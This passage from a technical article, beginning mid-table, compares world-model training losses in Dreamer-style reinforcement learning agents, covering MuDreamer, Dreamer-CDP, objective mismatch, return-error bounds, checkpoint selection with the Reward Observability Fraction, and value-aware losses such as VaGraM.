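| Mean of 20 tasks | 739.6 | 784.7 | 83.6 | 517.0 |
| Cup Catch | 957.1 | 930.8 | 27.9 | 904.5 |
| Reacher Hard | 499.2 | 733.0 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 792.9 | 582.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

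Cup Catch requires the agent to track a small ball. With video backgrounds, DreamerV3 did no better on it than a random policy, which scores 31.5, while MuDreamer's score barely dropped. DreamerPro, which also has no decoder, averaged 445.2 over the 20 tasks, so much of the gain over DreamerV3 comes from dropping reconstruction rather than from what MuDreamer replaces it with. Neither MuDreamer nor DreamerV3 learned Reacher Hard or Cartpole Swingup Sparse with video backgrounds. Rewards are probably too rare for the value prediction to help, at least in Cartpole Swingup Sparse. All these averages come from three runs per task.

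MuDreamer is sensitive to the weights of the dynamics loss. Burchi and Timofte weight the term that improves the prediction at 0.95 and the term that makes the encoding more predictable at 0.05. Changing these to 0.9 and 0.1 lowered the mean score to 673.7, almost as low as removing action prediction did. With the DreamerV3 weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the score was 601.1. They report that a large weight on the second term limits how much the latent state can store. In DreamerV3, the decoder strongly counteracts this, so removing the decoder changes which weights work.

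### Dreamer-CDP's feature prediction

The value and action predictions did not carry over well to Crafter. *Dreamer-CDP* gives these scores:

| Agent | What replaces pixel reconstruction | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | nothing, it keeps the decoder | 14.5% |
| DreamerPro | cluster assignments of the image | 4.7% |
| MuDreamer | values and actions | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP | the encoder's features | 16.2% |

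MuDreamer's result is probably weak because the action signal provides little information in Crafter. Dreamer-CDP predicts much more at each step. A small network takes the recurrent part of the latent state, which does not yet include the current image, and predicts the feature vector that the encoder will produce from that image. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the two vectors. A stop-gradient on the encoder's output prevents the model from lowering the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The encoder still learns from this loss through the earlier images that shaped the recurrent state.

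The stop-gradient alone does not rule out collapse to constant features. *Dreamer-CDP* relies on earlier theoretical work on keeping the predictor close to its best solution while the encoder changes. It therefore trains the predictor and the recurrent model with a learning rate of 0.0004 and the encoder with a rate of 0.000006, about 67 times lower.

Feature prediction alone was not enough, since removing the usual dynamics losses cut the score to 6.3%. Dreamer-CDP's lead over DreamerV3 is within the variation between runs, and it earned less total reward (9.8 compared with 11.7). It could still score higher because the Crafter score favours rare achievements.

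The cosine loss is so small that its designers gave it a weight of 500. HarmonyDream could set this weight automatically only if the loss were changed. Its formula makes σ equal to the average loss, but the negative cosine is below zero whenever the prediction is roughly right. σ would therefore shrink towards zero, and the weight would grow without limit. Using one minus the cosine instead would keep the loss positive and leave its gradient unchanged.

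Feature prediction is not always as good a substitute for pixel prediction as it was in Crafter. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compared DreamerV3 with R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer, which both learn from the encoder's features, after exploration without a task reward. DreamerV3 generally did better, both with body sensors and in Craftax, but R2-Dreamer transferred well between walking tasks when it learned from body sensors. The three models used different loss weights, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

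## Choosing weights by their effect on decisions

Models without a pixel decoder still need loss weights. HarmonyDream is designed to make losses similar in size and GradNorm to make gradients similar in length, but neither target guarantees accurate predictions where a mistake would change the agent's action.

Suppose a careful pull on a lever always succeeds and earns 8, while a careless one succeeds half the time and earns 4 on average. Model A predicts 11 for the careful pull and 7 for the careless one. Model B predicts 5.9 and 6.1. Measured against the average rewards, the mean squared error is 9 for A and about 4.4 for B. Although B's reward loss is about half of A's, an agent using B picks the careless pull, while an agent using A picks the careful one.

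### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Designers train a model to predict accurately, then use it to earn reward, but better predictions need not bring more reward. A perfect model would serve both objectives, but Murphy points out that an agent's model can almost never represent its environment exactly.

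Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running cheetah. When they measured likelihood on expert trajectories, models with higher likelihood tended to yield more reward. This trend did not hold when they measured likelihood on data from the whole range of states and actions.

They also took a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. This experiment shows that such models exist, but because they searched for one deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

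More recently, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary training in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* They continued training models that plan towards a goal image, in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. From each test state, they ran 128 candidate plans in the simulator to compare the model's pick with the true outcomes. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the picks improved significantly in only seven. In one case, a cube-moving task, the error fell by 23% and the model changed its pick in 80% of states, but only 13% of the picks improved and 16% got worse.

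They explain this by separating the errors that can change a choice from those that can't. If a model overestimates the cost of every candidate by the same amount, or multiplies all the costs by the same positive factor, the ranking stays the same. The Decision-Relevant Residual is the error that remains after the best correction by shifting and positively rescaling the predictions. In the lever example, subtracting 3 from both of model A's predictions makes them exact, so its residual is zero. Model B has the order wrong, and the best correction leaves an error of about 2 on each pull. Across the 18 cases, improvement in the picks had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the reduction in this residual and 0.61 with the reduction in prediction error.

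The residual would be hard to use as a training loss on a physical robot, which can't try 128 plans from the same state. It also doesn't count a constant error, which is harmless only if the plans are equally long. For example, if a reward head adds 3 to the reward at every step, the agent will prefer plans that keep the episode going.

### From prediction errors to errors in return

Theory offers another way to compare the losses, by calculating how much each kind of error can distort the predicted return. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, consider a fixed policy whose true return is J and whose return inside the learned model is Ĵ. They prove that

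|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γK_r(1 + K_π) ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γK_f(1 + K_π))]

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the predicted reward and next state, and γ is the discount factor. K_f, K_r and K_π limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change with their inputs.

The first term adds up a reward error of ε_rew at every step, discounted by γ. The second accounts for state errors that compound over time. A dynamics error displaces the predicted state by up to ε_dyn, and the policy then reacts to the wrong state. By the next step, the displacement can grow by a factor of K_f(1 + K_π), and the model adds a new error to it.

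With γ = 0.9, K_r = 1 and K_f = K_π = 0.5, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by about 42. If K_f rises to 0.7, the dynamics multiplier increases to about 245. Accurate dynamics therefore matter more when small differences between states tend to grow.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and requires γK_f(1 + K_π) to be below 1, so differences between states must not grow much from step to step. Robot manipulation easily violates this condition, because moving the gripper by a millimetre can determine whether it catches the lever. The proof also uses the worst-case errors over all states and actions, including those missing from the data. Jiang's counterexample for reward prediction showed that a model can fit its data perfectly and still make a disastrous error elsewhere.

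The two multipliers can't serve directly as loss weights. They apply to the largest errors, while L_r and L_o average squared errors or similar quantities over the data. The bound has no observation loss, because its model predicts the state directly. It also treats the two errors as fixed, but in a joint model a larger w_r changes both.

The bound is usually loose as well. It held on all 525 small test problems that Timor and colleagues checked, but the median bound was about 29 times the true gap on one group of problems and 286 times on the other. The general idea that carries over to loss weights is that the right balance depends on the discount factor and on how errors spread in a particular environment. Neither of these affects HarmonyDream's or GradNorm's targets.

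Timor and colleagues also show that random reward noise leaves the policy gradient correct on average if the noise averages to zero, and that imagining more trajectories reduces its effect. More trajectories do not remove a systematic error that favours some actions over others. A trained reward head makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same latent state, so most of its errors are probably systematic.

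### Dividing a data budget

Timor and colleagues use the bound to decide how many samples to collect for each prediction. They assume that the errors shrink as powers of the number of samples, N_dyn^(−α) for the dynamics and N_rew^(−β) for the reward, and that the samples cost c_dyn and c_rew each. The bound is then smallest when

N_dyn / N_rew = (α/β) × [γK_r(1 + K_π) / (1 − γK_f(1 + K_π))] × (c_rew/c_dyn) × (ε_dyn/ε_rew)

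In a synthetic control problem, they measured α = 0.11 and β = 0.96. Doubling the data therefore cut the dynamics error by only 7% and the reward error by about 49%. With their fitted curves, the sensitivities from the first example and equal costs, a budget of one million samples would go to about 939,000 state transitions and 61,000 rewards.

This rule is useful when people have to label rewards by hand. In a Dreamer-type agent, each stored step already includes its reward, so there is nothing to divide. The fast decline of the reward error also doesn't justify a small w_r, because the experiment trained dynamics and reward in separate networks, where neither loss could dominate the other.

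The sensitivities are hard to choose even for data budgets. On a set of standard control problems, the formula with worst-case sensitivities overshot the best ratio by a factor of about 2,000. It became accurate when Timor and colleagues measured how strongly model errors affected the return, but they acknowledge that such measurements may be impractical for large systems. A 2,000-fold error in a loss weight would be worse than the hundredfold imbalance that Ma and colleagues set out to correct.

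### Validation loss and the Reward Observability Fraction

A designer could instead try several weights and keep the model with the best score on held-out data. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) tested whether such scores predict how well an agent performs. They trained a small Dreamer-like model on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently. They saved a copy of the model every five epochs and ran a planner with each copy for 20 episodes.

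In one run, the average return rose to 153 by epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving. Performance collapsed in five of eight training runs with different random seeds. In one comparison, the run with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return.

They had hoped that a new measure, the Reward Observability Fraction (ROF), would detect the problem. It asks how much of what the reward head responds to will show up in later observations. They first approximate the model by a linear one around a given latent state. A direction in the latent space is observable if a small change along it alters at least one of the next 25 predicted observations, counting the current one. If g is the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to the latent state, and Pg is the part of g that lies in the observable directions, then

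ROF = ‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖²

For example, suppose the latent state has two dimensions, only the first is observable, and g = (3, 4). ROF is then 9/25 = 0.36. A low value means the reward prediction depends largely on quantities that future observations can't correct.

ROF depends on the units of the latent state. Doubling the values of the first dimension changes g to (1.5, 4) and lowers ROF to 0.12, although the model makes the same predictions. In the first run that Smolyanskiy and Shock studied, ROF had a correlation of −0.71 with return, and early versions of their paper recommended it for choosing models. They withdrew the recommendation after further runs, in which correlations were as high as +0.79.

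They then screened 27 measures, including validation loss, errors in multi-step predictions and ROF itself. They summarized each in four ways, giving 108 candidate predictors of collapse. Over 17 training runs, none did better than chance once they corrected for the number of candidates. The best had an absolute correlation of 0.82, but on 12 new runs its correlations with the two measures of performance were only −0.17 and −0.09.

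Validation loss can mislead partly because it tests the model on the human pilots' flights, after the model has received the latest observation. The planner needs predictions up to 25 steps ahead, under actions it chooses itself. The model predicted a reward of about −80 for a crash it had observed, close to the true −100, but only −7 to −10 for a crash it had to foresee. This error also occurred in healthy runs, so it doesn't explain the collapses, whose cause remains unknown. But it shows that a reward head can look accurate in validation and still give a planner little warning of a crash.

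Smolyanskiy and Shock's test was narrow, with all the collapse experiments run on LunarLander. They used the simple control task Reacher as a contrast, and collapse never occurred there. They did not vary the loss weights, and there was no large pixel loss because LunarLander's observations are eight numbers. Their advice to test models in the real environment still seems sound for choosing weights. One run per weight is not enough, because the same seed and settings led to collapse on one type of graphics card and a healthy run on another.

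### Weighting errors by predicted value

Value-aware training includes the agent's goal in the model's loss. A prediction error matters mainly if it changes the estimate from the agent's value function V. An early method, value-aware model learning (VAML), therefore penalized the squared difference between the values of the predicted and true next states.

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in this loss. The model can predict states far from any in the data, where V is untrained and its output is meaningless, and many wrong states have the same value as the right one. In a pendulum task, a small neural network trained with VAML learned to predict states that the pendulum could not reach, then diverged when the value function changed.

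Their method, VaGraM, evaluates only the slope of V, and only at states the agent has really visited. For a predicted next state ŝ and a true one s, the loss is

Σ_j (∂V/∂s_j)² (ŝ_j − s_j)²

summed over the dimensions j of the state. This is an ordinary squared error with a separate weight for each dimension and each example. If V rises by 10 per unit of lever position and by 0.1 per unit of lamp brightness, the weights are 100 and 0.01. Squaring each dimension separately also stops errors from cancelling. With slopes of 1 in both dimensions, errors of 5 and −5 leave the estimated value unchanged, but VaGraM still gives a loss of 50.

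In the two-factor toy case, a correct value function has no slope along the large, irrelevant factor a. A reconstruction loss weighted this way would therefore ignore a and keep the reward factor b, which HarmonyDream's weights could not do.

Voelcker and colleagues tested VaGraM on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, against the usual maximum-likelihood loss. They averaged 16 runs:

| Test | Maximum likelihood | VaGraM |
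|---|---|---|
| Full-size model | solves the task | equally good |
| Smallest model | can't keep the robot upright | almost full performance |
| 5 irrelevant state dimensions added | close to normal | close to normal |
| 15 added | much worse | significantly better than maximum likelihood |
| 20 added | not reliably stable | not reliably stable |

The weighting helped when the model was too small to predict everything, which is also when domination does the most harm. The result may not carry over to images, which Voelcker and colleagues left to future work. Each dimension of Hopper's short state vector has a fixed meaning, whereas a pixel can show the lever in one frame and the wall in the next.

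*Boosting World Models Learning via Latent-Space Value Alignment* (ICML 2026) applies a related idea to models that learn from images. Its Value-Aligned World Model keeps the reconstruction loss and adds a term that favours value-relevant information in the latent state. The method consistently improved existing agents on Atari 100K and the DeepMind Control Suite, with little extra computation.

### Poor value estimates

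An agent has no good value function when training starts. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) notes that early policy updates in imagination depend on value estimates that the agent has not yet fitted to real returns. If those estimates also set the loss weights, the model may discard information the agent will need later.

The toy case shows how accurate the estimates must be. With one latent dimension, keeping a gives a loss equal to the square of V's slope along b, and keeping b gives a loss of 100 times the square of V's slope along a. The model therefore keeps b only if V is more than ten times as steep along b as along a. With an untrained value function that has similar slopes in both directions, the model would keep a, the irrelevant factor.

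In a Dreamer-type agent, this mistake could sustain itself. The critic takes only the latent state as input, so once b is missing from it, the critic can't learn that b matters. VaGraM's value function can still learn this later because it takes the full state as input.

The Value-Aligned World Model addresses the objection with an adaptive weight, which lets the model learn the basic rules of the environment first and then gradually shifts training toward details that affect decisions. Keeping the reconstruction loss should also help preserve information whose value the agent hasn't yet learned, as long as the reconstruction loss doesn't itself displace that information.

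Better estimates don't remove every problem with value-aware losses. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that the usual forms of these losses, including MuZero's, do not always lead to the correct model and value function. They propose corrections, and find that models that represent randomness have an advantage even where a deterministic model can predict values accurately.

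A single value can also carry too little information. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, built a DreamerV3-style test in which the task depended on four known quantities and the images contained a large distractor. A simple probe of the latent state recovered only 10% of the variation in the four quantities when the model learned to predict one value, and 76.5% when it learned to predict all four quantities. Vakalis concludes that giving the single value a larger weight could not have closed the gap in this setting. Each additional independent value the model learned to predict added one more quantity to the latent state.

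In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy on the same objective, a lower bound they derive on the expected return. The model learns to produce transitions that a classifier can't distinguish from real ones, while the policy learns to avoid states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. An algorithm loosely based on this bound was competitive with earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where rewards are hard to find.
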